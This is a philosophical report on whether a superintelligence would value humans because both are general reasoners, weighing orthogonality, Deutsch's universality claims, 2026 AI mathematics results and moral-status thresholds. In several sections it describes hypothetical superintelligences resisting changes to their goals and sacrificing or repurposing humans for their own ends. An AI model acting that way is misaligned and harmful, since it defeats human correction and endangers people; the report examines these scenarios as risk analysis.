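# Would a superintelligence value humans because we too are general reasoners?

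## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. Writers on AI risk mostly assume that its builders would have to give it some concern for humans, because a very intelligent machine could just as easily be callous. Some philosophers and scientists disagree. They think any being that can reason about anything will recognise the moral worth of other beings that can do so. Humans can, so a superintelligence would come to value humans, whatever its builders intended. In this report, "the shared-reason argument" refers to this line of reasoning.

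Much depends on whether the shared-reason argument is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that designers must choose a superintelligence's original motivations, and choose them well, because it might be able to thwart anyone who later tried to stop it. He called the choice of its top goal a matter "of the utmost importance". If the shared-reason argument holds, designers would only have to build something that thinks well, and regard for humans would follow from the thinking. As the philosopher Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, nobody needs to worry about harm from a superintelligence if it necessarily has good goals. But if developers rely on the argument and it fails, they will have built a very powerful agent with whatever goals their methods happened to produce.

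At least some people become kinder as they learn more and reflect on themselves, which lends the idea some support. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts this but treats the trend as a contingent fact about humans, from which we can infer little about machines. According to the shared-reason argument, the trend is no accident, because something in reasoning itself leads to kindness. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of work on machine consciousness, describes a version of this hope drawn from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, on which agents of superhuman rationality should be benevolent if rationality and morality are deeply correlated.

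### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises, each with a short name.

1. Same kind: humans and a superintelligence are both general reasoners.
2. Worth: general reasoners have moral worth.
3. Knowledge: a superintelligence would see that they do.
4. Motivation: seeing it would move the superintelligence to act accordingly.
5. Outcome: if it acted accordingly, humans would be left alive, free and well.

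The conclusion needs all five premises, and people can easily go from accepting one to assuming the next without noticing. For example, someone who says "a mind that smart would know better" has asserted premise 3 and is probably assuming 4 and 5.

Premise 5 needs defending. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) examines the broader claim that any highly intelligent agent would be moral, and lists the assumptions that claim requires. One is that the true moral claims are good for humans if AIs apply them. If the right morality is utilitarian, so that the best act is the one producing the most happiness, a powerful AI acting on it might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that need less of both to be happy. Dung accepts the general point in a footnote, saying that if human extinction were morally good, a morally adequate superintelligence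 might cause it, and then people probably ought not to resist. That may be right about ethics, but it means the argument can't show that humans would be safe unless premise 5 is true.

A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) describes another route to the same outcome. Superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day realise that humans do not matter at all, and set them aside for some higher purpose. In this scenario premise 2 is false, and the machines discover this by reasoning well.

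### Reasoners and moral worth

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does things that no single scientist could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

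A general reasoner is a being that can reason about any subject, including ones that neither evolution nor any engineer prepared it for. Humans evolved as foragers and hunters, yet people now prove theorems about infinite sets. The chess computer Deep Blue, by contrast, could not have switched to playing draughts. "Superintelligence" refers to how well a being reasons, while "general reasoner" refers to the range of subjects it can reason about, so an ordinary person can be a general reasoner while falling far short of superintelligence. The physicist David Deutsch defends a strong version of premise 1, on which people are already "universal explainers", able in principle to create and understand any explanation.

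A being has moral worth if it matters for its own sake, so that others have duties to it whether or not it is useful to them. A vandal who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner, not the car. If he breaks the owner's arm, he wrongs her directly, even if she is useful to no one.

When writers on AI discuss moral worth, they often ask whether machines could be wronged. In their survey of the field, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) separate two questions: how to stop thinking machines from harming humans, and what moral status the machines themselves have. The shared-reason argument connects these questions. If the ability to reason would give a machine moral worth, it gives humans moral worth too, and the machine is well placed to notice this.

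### Two routes from worth to action

Defenders can get through premises 2 to 4 by two routes, and an objection that damages one may leave the other standing.

On the discovery route, the worth of reasoners is a fact that a superintelligence would discover as it would other difficult facts. This assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist about slavery thinks it was wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved. Given realism and premise 2, premise 3 needs fairly little further argument. Bostrom does not think intelligence makes a machine safe, but he grants that if reasoning and evidence can answer moral questions, a superintelligence would answer them correctly more often than people do.

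Premise 4 is harder to defend. To get from knowing to doing, the discovery route usually relies on motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it. On this view, a woman who finds a wallet and sincerely says she ought to return it feels at least some pull towards returning it, though greed may outweigh it. Externalists think she could be sincere and feel no pull at all. Dung's example is the amoralist, who could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on what people ought to do and is wholly unmoved by them. Many internalists hold only a conditional version, on which the motive follows if the person is, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. That version helps the argument much less, since a superintelligence might not meet the condition.

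Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of metaethicists (specialists in the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. The discovery route needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were statistically independent, roughly 27% of these specialists would hold both, and Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower the figure. The survey can't settle who is right, but it suggests that the combination is much less popular than realism.

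A designer could supply the missing motive by building a machine that wants to do whatever is right. That might be an excellent plan, but it would give up the distinctive promise of the shared-reason argument, because the machine's regard for humans would then depend on a motive its designer put there.

The commitment route starts from rational agency, the capacity to choose ends and act on reasons one can examine, and does not rely on moral facts that are there to be discovered. The argument is that an agent that acts for reasons must treat its own agency as worth protecting simply because it is an agent. Humans are agents too, so it would contradict itself if it denied them the standing it claims for itself. Kant and, in the twentieth century, Christine Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth made arguments of this kind, though they differ over what the agent is committed to.

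Chess is a rough analogy. A player who moves her bishop diagonally accepts a rule that also covers her opponent's bishops. She can't exempt herself from it and still be playing chess, but she can quit the game. The philosophers who take this route hold that nobody can quit agency, because even deciding to quit would be an act.

In this argument, knowing that humans have worth is nearly the same as being motivated to care about them, because an agent already accepts their worth by acting at all. The difficulty is instead whether a superintelligence would be an agent in the required sense, and whether it would mind contradicting itself if the contradictory policy worked better.

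### Goals and the paperclip maximiser

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves another goal. Listening to music is a final goal for many people. Filing a tax return, an example from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is instrumental for nearly everyone, because people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they actually want. An agent can quite easily be reasoned out of an instrumental goal. For example, someone who learns that he owes no return this year will stop filling in the form. It is much less clear whether an agent could be reasoned out of a final goal, and premise 4 depends on this if a superintelligence starts out with final goals that leave no room for humans. The best-known reason for doubt is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost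 any final goal, however intelligent it was.

The standard test case is the paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is more paperclips. Bostrom used it in 2003 to illustrate how arbitrary a superintelligence's goal might be, and added that such a machine would resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on a forum devoted to rationality and AI, gives an exact definition. The agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible future, is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. If the paperclips that ever exist last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, then up to a constant factor the value of that future is

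U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the agent always prefers the action from which it expects the larger sum. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the agent never has enough. No term in the sum refers to people. A person counts only as a possible cause of paperclips, an obstacle to them, or a supply of atoms.

Few people expect a real AI to be this simple. Yudkowsky and Soares's website uses tiny titanium cubes and cheesecake for the same purpose, but *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on that site, predicts that the preferences of actual AIs will be "wildly complex". The simple agent is still useful because it has no sympathy, habit or other motive that might favour humans. If it ended up sparing them for their own sake, its reasoning would have to be the cause.

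The paperclip maximiser satisfies premise 1 by stipulation, since it can think about ethics as well as it can about metallurgy. Believers in the shared-reason argument therefore have to claim either that such an agent is impossible or that it would not stay a paperclip maximiser for long. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) presents an argument for the second claim before disputing it. On this argument, a superintelligence exceeds humans in virtually all domains, including ethics, so it would surely realise how unethical it is to kill everyone for paperclips and would change its goal. Dung answers that the machine might realise this and still have no motive to change, because it would judge the change by its current goal, and the change would probably mean fewer paperclips.

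### Four arguments that resemble it

People often mix this argument with several other reasons for expecting a superintelligence to treat humans well. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, distinguished three ways in which intelligence might improve conduct: through instrumental motives, through lasting benevolent dispositions, and through valuing human welfare intrinsically. They thought each was either insufficient or unlikely to arise without deliberate design. The shared-reason argument differs from the other reasons in its conclusion, which is that a superintelligence would value humans for their own sake without being designed to.

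One such argument holds that a sufficiently smart AI would be conscious, so it would care about pain and pleasure, and so it would feel for others in pain. Jim Davies cautiously raises a version of this in an aside in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence* (2016). He notes that affective empathy helps restrain bad conduct in humans, because people who catch another person's emotion are slower to hurt them, and suggests that conscious AIs might care more than unconscious ones. In *Michael Graziano*, an episode of PRISM's podcast, the Princeton neuroscientist likewise judges conscious AI likely to be safer than "zombie AI". On this account, the AI's empathy would protect people. That empathy might also extend to a mouse, which cannot do algebra, and a general reasoner that felt nothing would lack it.

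A superintelligence might also value humans out of curiosity. Fortune (2023) reported Elon Musk's hope that a "maximally curious" superintelligence would find humans more amusing than rocks in space, and replied with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them for entertainment. A powerful being's interest in humans would not necessarily make them safe. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's site, adds that a superintelligence could probably rearrange the matter in humans into something more interesting, whatever it had found interesting about them.

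Being useful to an AI is also a weak reason to expect good treatment from it. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans, because humans are such good simplifiers. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives chickens as a counterexample. Hens are still the most efficient way humanity has to make eggs, yet they have ended up in factory farms.

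Finally, the argument from gratitude holds that a superintelligence would look after humans as its parents. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* objects that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. It traces humans' care for their parents to specific circumstances such as long childhoods and grandparents who help raise children, none of which is likely to apply to an AI.

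*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, resembles the curiosity argument, although it uses the language of moral discovery. It argues that a superintelligence must recognise objective value and would preserve humanity for that reason. But the value it attributes to humans lies in traits such as romantic sensibility, multi-generational families and a "moderate intelligence" that seeks transcendence. A superintelligence would have no such reason to preserve a general reasoner that lacked these traits.

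One case separates the shared-reason argument from the four others. Suppose a superintelligence from another star, built by a civilisation unknown to us, reaches Earth and finds a man in dreamless sleep in a hut. It owes him nothing, because no human helped make it. His life has been quiet and repetitive, and he knows nothing that it doesn't already know. It can do any task he could do for it, and with less energy. It has a use for the atoms in the hut and in him, and it could take them without waking him. Affective empathy in Davies's sense responds to what someone is feeling, and the man feels no fear or pain. Empathy is still the least clear-cut of the four here, because a conscious machine might conceivably grieve for him anyway.

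But he has the capacity to reason about anything, and he might use it when he wakes. If the shared-reason argument is sound, that capacity is enough to give him the same protection as the most brilliant or lovable person alive.

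## Whether humans and a superintelligence are the same kind of reasoner

If the visitor from another star spares the sleeping man because he can reason, it must see him as a fellow reasoner. Few people see ants that way, and many fear that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Deutsch thinks this comparison is a mistake. In his view, a superintelligence might think much faster than people and remember much more, but people could in principle understand any thought it had.

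### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch went through his reasoning with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022. It has four steps.

1. A brain can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. So a brain's hardware can limit its owner's thinking only through speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
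4. So no explanation is closed to humans in principle, and a superintelligence would not stand to us as we stand to ants.

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. On Joseph Walker's podcast, in the episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch argued that such a machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A superintelligence would be a physical object, so an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute whatever it computed.

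The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand something that humans can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and that extra hardware wouldn't help us follow them. Deutsch replies that any specialised part of a brain, whether for love or for mathematical insight, affects the rest of the brain only by sending signals and changing chemical levels. A device that computed which signals to send could do the same job, so someone born without the part could have it added.

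### Running a program and understanding it

Computational universality is the ability to run any program, while explanatory universality is the ability to create and grasp any explanation. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, says the second "falls out of" the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what computers can compute. But a machine can have the first without the second. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine is a universal computer, as he mentioned in the debate with Pinker, but it has never explained anything. He said the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge.

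A clerk with unlimited paper, a book of rules and great patience could run any program by hand, including Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models had proved the hypothesis and produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Even at a minute a line, the clerk would need 290,000 hours to check it, or 145 working years of 2,000 hours. She would then know that the proof was sound, but she might still have no idea what the Riemann hypothesis was about.

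Deutsch told Patel that someone could probably program an ape's brain with a fully human intellect, though he thought it would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware. If he is right, the result would be a new person in the ape's brain, not an ape that had learned quantum theory. By the same reasoning, a human brain with enough extra memory might be able to run a superintelligence's program, but that wouldn't mean the human could understand what the superintelligence understands. To show that, Deutsch needs the further claim that the program humans already run is universal, which doesn't follow from the facts about hardware.

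Pinker doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea. He thinks of intelligence as an algorithm, or a set of them, that solves certain problems in certain environments and may fail in others. If so, humans and a superintelligence might just be specialised in different ways. Deutsch answered that someone in 1900 who wanted to know how to produce plentiful electricity by 2000 would never have guessed that one answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Nobody can list in advance the knowledge that a problem will require, so a problem-solver that can't think about some subjects will eventually get stuck.

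This is a good argument that a superintelligence would be a general reasoner, and human history suggests that people are too. But this doesn't show that either is a universal explainer. Someone might be able to think about every subject and still reach a point in some of them that she could never get past.

### People, cats and unthinkable thoughts

Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, unable to do simple tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. If these people could never understand quantum computing, not all humans are universal explainers.

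Deutsch accepts that brain damage can put an explanation out of someone's reach, but he thinks a quarter of the population is far too many for that to be the cause. He thinks these people lack the software, meaning the ideas and habits that a culture passes on, and that they could acquire it. He compares them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn foreign languages until they had to migrate, and then they learned quickly.

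Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which looks more like biology than choice. Deutsch said that some factor nobody had controlled for might explain the correlation, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. When Walker asked whether the heritability of behaviour limits his theory, Deutsch said it would "if it was true". Pinker replied that heritability is well above zero for almost every psychological trait that researchers can measure.

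Pinker is more convincing than Deutsch on heritability, but this weakens Deutsch's position less than it may seem. Twin studies measure differences between people in a population. They can't show that there is any explanation a person could never understand, and someone with a low score might only be slower. Deutsch's reply is very hard to test, though, because whenever someone fails to learn something, he can say that they did not want it enough or that their culture had not prepared them.

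Some animals also seem to be creative. Patel described a cat that works out that pressing on a handle will open a door, climbs onto a countertop and jumps on the handle, without having seen anyone do that. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If cats have a little creativity, then creativity comes in degrees, and humans might be partway up a scale that continues far above them.

Deutsch thinks a cat can jump onto branches it has never seen before because it runs a very sophisticated inherited program. In his view, a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest is also running a program, and another wolf with the same program would do the same in its place. Telling a story about a wolf round a campfire takes less sophisticated programming, he says, but no wolf can do it. He may well be right about wolves, but his explanation relies on a sharp line between sophisticated programming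 and creativity, and he hasn't said how an observer could tell the two apart.

A subtler objection is that there may be thoughts we can't have and don't notice we lack, just as a cat doesn't notice that it can't do algebra. If some explanations were beyond every human, life would probably seem the same to us as it does now, because the explanations we know are all ones we could understand. The long record of human success in science is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that humans can understand any explanation.

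Deutsch generally answers such claims by saying that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Otherwise, he told Patel, the same reasoning would support any fantasy, such as that a robot reciting a script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians have explained one real limit by showing that some propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them. But Deutsch says people can still study an undecidable function that they can't evaluate.

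This is a fair reply to someone who insists that unthinkable thoughts exist, but it does not show that there are none. Deutsch admits that no experiment could prove his view wrong, and it would be risky to rely on the shared-reason argument if its first premise were merely a claim that nobody had refuted.

### 440 working years

Deutsch also grants that "any program" has to mean any program in principle, because people die and some computations would take longer than the age of the universe.

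In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The solution shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had on the order of 10,000 AI agents working at once, and they finished about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. If one agent-hour equals one hour of human work, then

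10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 440 working years

A career of 40 such years is 80,000 hours, so one person would need eleven careers.

The figure is rough. The count of 880,000 agent-hours is probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem along the way. But an agent-hour may be worth more than an hour of a mathematician's time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), or at least 148,000 per agent-hour. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 110,000 words an hour, roughly seven times as many as a person can read. The problem's history also suggests that an agent-hour may be worth more. The question goes back to work by Jean Leray in 1934, and five mathematicians working on nothing else since then would have put in more than 440 years between them by now.

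None of this contradicts Deutsch, because 440 years is finite and a large enough team could do that much work. His answer to the shortage of time is that people can speed themselves up. But that requires hardware nobody has yet, so it is little help to anyone who has to deal with a superintelligence before that hardware exists.

### Understanding what a machine has found

Finding a proof is usually much harder than following one, so people might keep up with a superintelligence's discoveries even if they could never have made them. In July, Fortune (2026) described AI as "reaching places where the human mind can’t follow", but mathematicians' experience since then suggests that this is mostly wrong so far.

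The best case is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It is a statement about polynomials which implies that, for most inputs to a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then worked to understand it. Their exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated 7 November, one day after the company's public announcement. It is under 30 pages long and organises the proof around four main steps.

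Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that PSI had told him of the proof several weeks earlier. If the four researchers had worked on it full time for six weeks, they would have spent 960 hours, or about half a working year. If the Navier–Stokes proof took as much effort to understand, understanding it would take roughly 1/900 of the effort of finding it. This estimate could be far off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for understanding to take nearly as long as discovery.

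The four were unusually well prepared, since they had proved a special case of the conjecture in August. They also had help from Anthropic's public models. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. So a proof that some humans can reach can still be beyond nearly everyone else at the time, including one of the people who first asked the question.

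The volume of AI results is a bigger obstacle to human understanding than their difficulty. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She compared the AI's paper to something written by a person on psychedelics, but about three weeks later she gave a talk on the proof (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). If each result took half a working year to understand, though, one person could get through about eighty in a 40-year career, less than a quarter of what OpenAI published that day.

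People may also stop trying to understand what AI produces. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. For its 2027 meeting, it requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The committee's worry is that authors will not bother to understand these proofs, since the rule would make little sense if it thought the proofs were beyond human understanding.

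This is good evidence against the idea that AI reasoning is already beyond human minds in principle, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Present systems learned mathematics from human writing and mostly extend ideas humans had already developed. A much more capable system might work with concepts that would take a person a lifetime to learn, and the record of 2026 does not rule that out.

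### Whether present AI systems create explanations

Deutsch has long held that today's kind of AI is not a universal explainer and is not on the way to becoming one. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Clifford Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI (artificial general intelligence, his term for a machine that can think in all the ways people can). He called AI the opposite of AGI. In his view, an AGI would be a person and could not be both creative and obedient. He told Pinker that he did not think ChatGPT was creative, and that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

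The results of 2026 are hard to describe as the work of a system that only rearranges what experts already believe. Moshkovitz called the construction in the Unique Games proof completely new. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast computers can multiply large matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had not expected any proof that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central problem of his field.

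A defender of Deutsch could reply that the ideas are still largely human. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen (2026) regards the mathematical ideas of AI systems as a product of the human mathematical community. PSI acknowledges that its proof builds on the work of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Credit in the Navier–Stokes case is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI used its model to finish the job after rumours of his method reached the company. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw his unpublished work. But human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, and we still credit them with creating new ones.

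Another reply is that a proof is not an explanation. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. People get little clarity from seventeen million lines of code. This reply is harder to apply to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, because four experts who worked through it found key ideas that they could connect to several areas of mathematics. It seems strained to say that the explanation didn't exist until they read it.

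Deutsch's strongest remaining argument concerns the choice of problems. Responding to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed for a future model, he said that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). The evidence still favours him somewhat on this point. OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents and passed useful findings between the groups. Human researchers also still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

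Critics suspect that people are changing the criteria for creativity as AI meets them. Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who told him, within a week of the Riemann proof, that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Very few humans have either. The charge is less fair to Deutsch, who had already told Patel in 2022 that an AI could carry out a person's idea but could not have had the idea for the smartphone. Still, it is strange to require an explainer to choose which problem to work on, since a student who solves a problem her supervisor picked has still explained something.

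If current AI systems do create explanations, Deutsch was wrong about what this technology can do, but his version of the premise gains support, because machines and humans then share the ability he cares about. If they don't, a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without being a universal explainer. Its successors might outperform people at almost every kind of thinking and still not be universal explainers, so a superintelligence need not be a person in Deutsch's sense.

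### What kind of sameness the premise needs

The shared-reason argument doesn't require most of what Deutsch claims. It requires humans and a superintelligence to be general reasoners, able to reason about any subject, even if some explanations are too hard for humans. They don't have to think in the same way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI doesn't think or reason as humans do, but both could still reason about the same subjects. This weaker premise is probably true, because humans are already general reasoners and a machine that could handle only some subjects would hardly count as a superintelligence.

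But a difference of degree might matter just as much in practice. If we treat the Navier–Stokes agents as a single reasoner, and again assume that an agent-hour equals an hour of human work, the group does 100,000 seconds of thinking, more than a day's worth, in the ten seconds a person takes to think of an objection. The person is the same kind of reasoner, and her objection may be good. But she can't check the group's work as it goes or bargain with it as an equal, and it may have moved on by the time she has spoken. Whether so large a difference would also affect her moral worth is a separate question.

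Parents and a four-year-old are also reasoners of the same kind, but the parents decide where the family lives, and the child's views may carry little weight, however much they love her. She will catch up in time without anyone redesigning her brain. Adults would catch up with a superintelligence only if someone extended their speed and memory. Deutsch argues in his third step that this is possible, but by then the superintelligence might decide whether it happens.

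## Whether the power to reason gives equal moral worth above a threshold

Parents who overrule a four-year-old about where to live don't think she matters less than they do. Defenders of the shared-reason argument hope a superintelligence would think of adult humans the same way. According to premise 2, general reasoners have moral worth, but a human could still have far less of it than a superintelligence. The visitor from another star might agree that the sleeping man has some moral worth and still decide that his atoms would be better used for something else. He is safe only if his worth equals the visitor's or is not far below it.

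### Points inside a circle

Philosophers usually call moral worth "moral status", and they disagree about whether it comes in degrees. On a threshold view, all beings with enough of some capacity have equal worth, even if some have much more of it than others. On a scalar view, worth increases with the capacity. Suppose we could score reasoning, and a typical adult scored 100 and a superintelligence 100,000. With a threshold at 50, the two have equal worth. On the simplest scalar view, where worth is proportional to the score, the superintelligence has a thousand times as much.

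Few people would accept the scalar view of human beings, because it would make murdering a brilliant lawyer worse than murdering the man who cleans her office. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009) writes that he knows of no one who believes that the less autonomous someone is, the more readily others may sacrifice them. But the threshold view needs a defence too. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that critics find it arbitrary for differences in capacity to matter between mice and dolphins but not between young children and adults.

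John Rawls answered this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the idea of a range property. Floris (2023) explains in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* that this is a yes-or-no property that a thing has when some of its measurable properties fall within a certain range. Rawls's example was being inside a circle. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 from the centre and a point 0.9 from the centre are both inside, and neither is more inside than the other. For people, Rawls's range property was having at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life.

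The circle shows that things can be equal in one respect and differ in another. It doesn't show why we should care whether a point is inside the circle but not about its distance from the centre, which is just as real. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) offers a reason. He thinks respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents. A polling clerk, for example, gives one ballot paper to each adult on the register. If she quizzed the voters and gave extra papers to the best informed, she would insult the rest, even if her marking was fair.

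Carter (2021) points out in *Basic Equality Revisited* that people can have good reasons to attend only to the range property without denying the differences beneath it. So it is no objection to Carter that a superintelligence could presumably measure human abilities very accurately. A bigger problem is that opacity suits some relationships better than others. A surgeon has to judge whether a patient understands enough to consent, and parents can't treat a four-year-old as opaque. A superintelligence might think its position was closer to the surgeon's or the parents' than to the clerk's.

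Carter also holds that a person's status is socially constructed, and that it ought to be constructed so that it depends on the range property. This fits poorly with the discovery route, which treats worth as a fact to be discovered. If Carter is right, a superintelligence would find that humans have unequal abilities but good reasons to ignore that inequality among themselves, and it would still need its own reason to do the same.

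### Enhanced humans

Philosophers had a very similar argument about genetic enhancement. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that people with greatly improved minds would be enhanced persons, not a new kind of being with a higher status. He noted that people already differ widely in the capacities that make them persons, and we don't rank their worth accordingly. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), he based the high status of persons on the capacity to be accountable for reasons. If someone can give reasons and respond to them, we should generally reason with her rather than manipulate her, and it is hard to see how doing this better would entitle her to anything more.

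McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to capacities we already have, but doubts that he is right about new ones. He imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when evolution enhanced several animal capacities together, so further enhancement might produce something else that matters as much. One candidate is a strong form of free will that many people believe they have but may not. Another is the ability to experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which might be better for moral agency than empathy.

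McMahan finds the idea of a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. His suspicion is reasonable, since we would like there to be no moral status higher than ours, and that makes our confidence that there is none poor evidence. But the belief may still be true, and Buchanan has argued for it.

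Even if McMahan is right, humans might not lose much. He supposes that people may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from wrongful killing. If the others were supra-persons, he thinks saving 950 or 900 of them might be enough. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures, a human counts for between 50% and 95% of a supra-person, which is far more weight than we give pigs relative to ourselves. A superintelligence that accepted these figures would still need an extraordinary reason to kill the man in the hut. But McMahan chose the numbers only to illustrate the idea, and nobody knows how to work out the right ones.

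The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ours, are possible and that it would be bad to create them. He worries that it might become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the benefit of post-persons, perhaps in lethal medical experiments. According to Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Agar predicts that post-persons would leave us worse off because the existence of people has left animals such as rhesus monkeys worse off.

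Douglas is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but rejects this prediction. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, whereas humans often mistreat animals. The right comparison is a world in which humans treated monkeys only as they should, and it isn't clear that monkeys would be worse off in that world than in one without people.

The same correction applies to anyone who cites factory farming against premise 2, which is about what humans are owed. Factory farming shows what powerful beings do when they ignore or misjudge the worth of others, so it bears on premises 3 and 4. Still, Douglas argues that creating post-persons might be right even if it left everyone else worse off, because the post-persons' lives could be so rich.

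### Stronger interests

A being can have a stronger claim than another without having higher worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of a woman and a rabbit who are both about to die. If the woman would lose far more by dying, we have a much stronger reason to save her, even if she and the rabbit have the same moral status.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient" and one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They focus on super-beneficiaries, whose possibility is less controversial, and suggest many ways to produce them.

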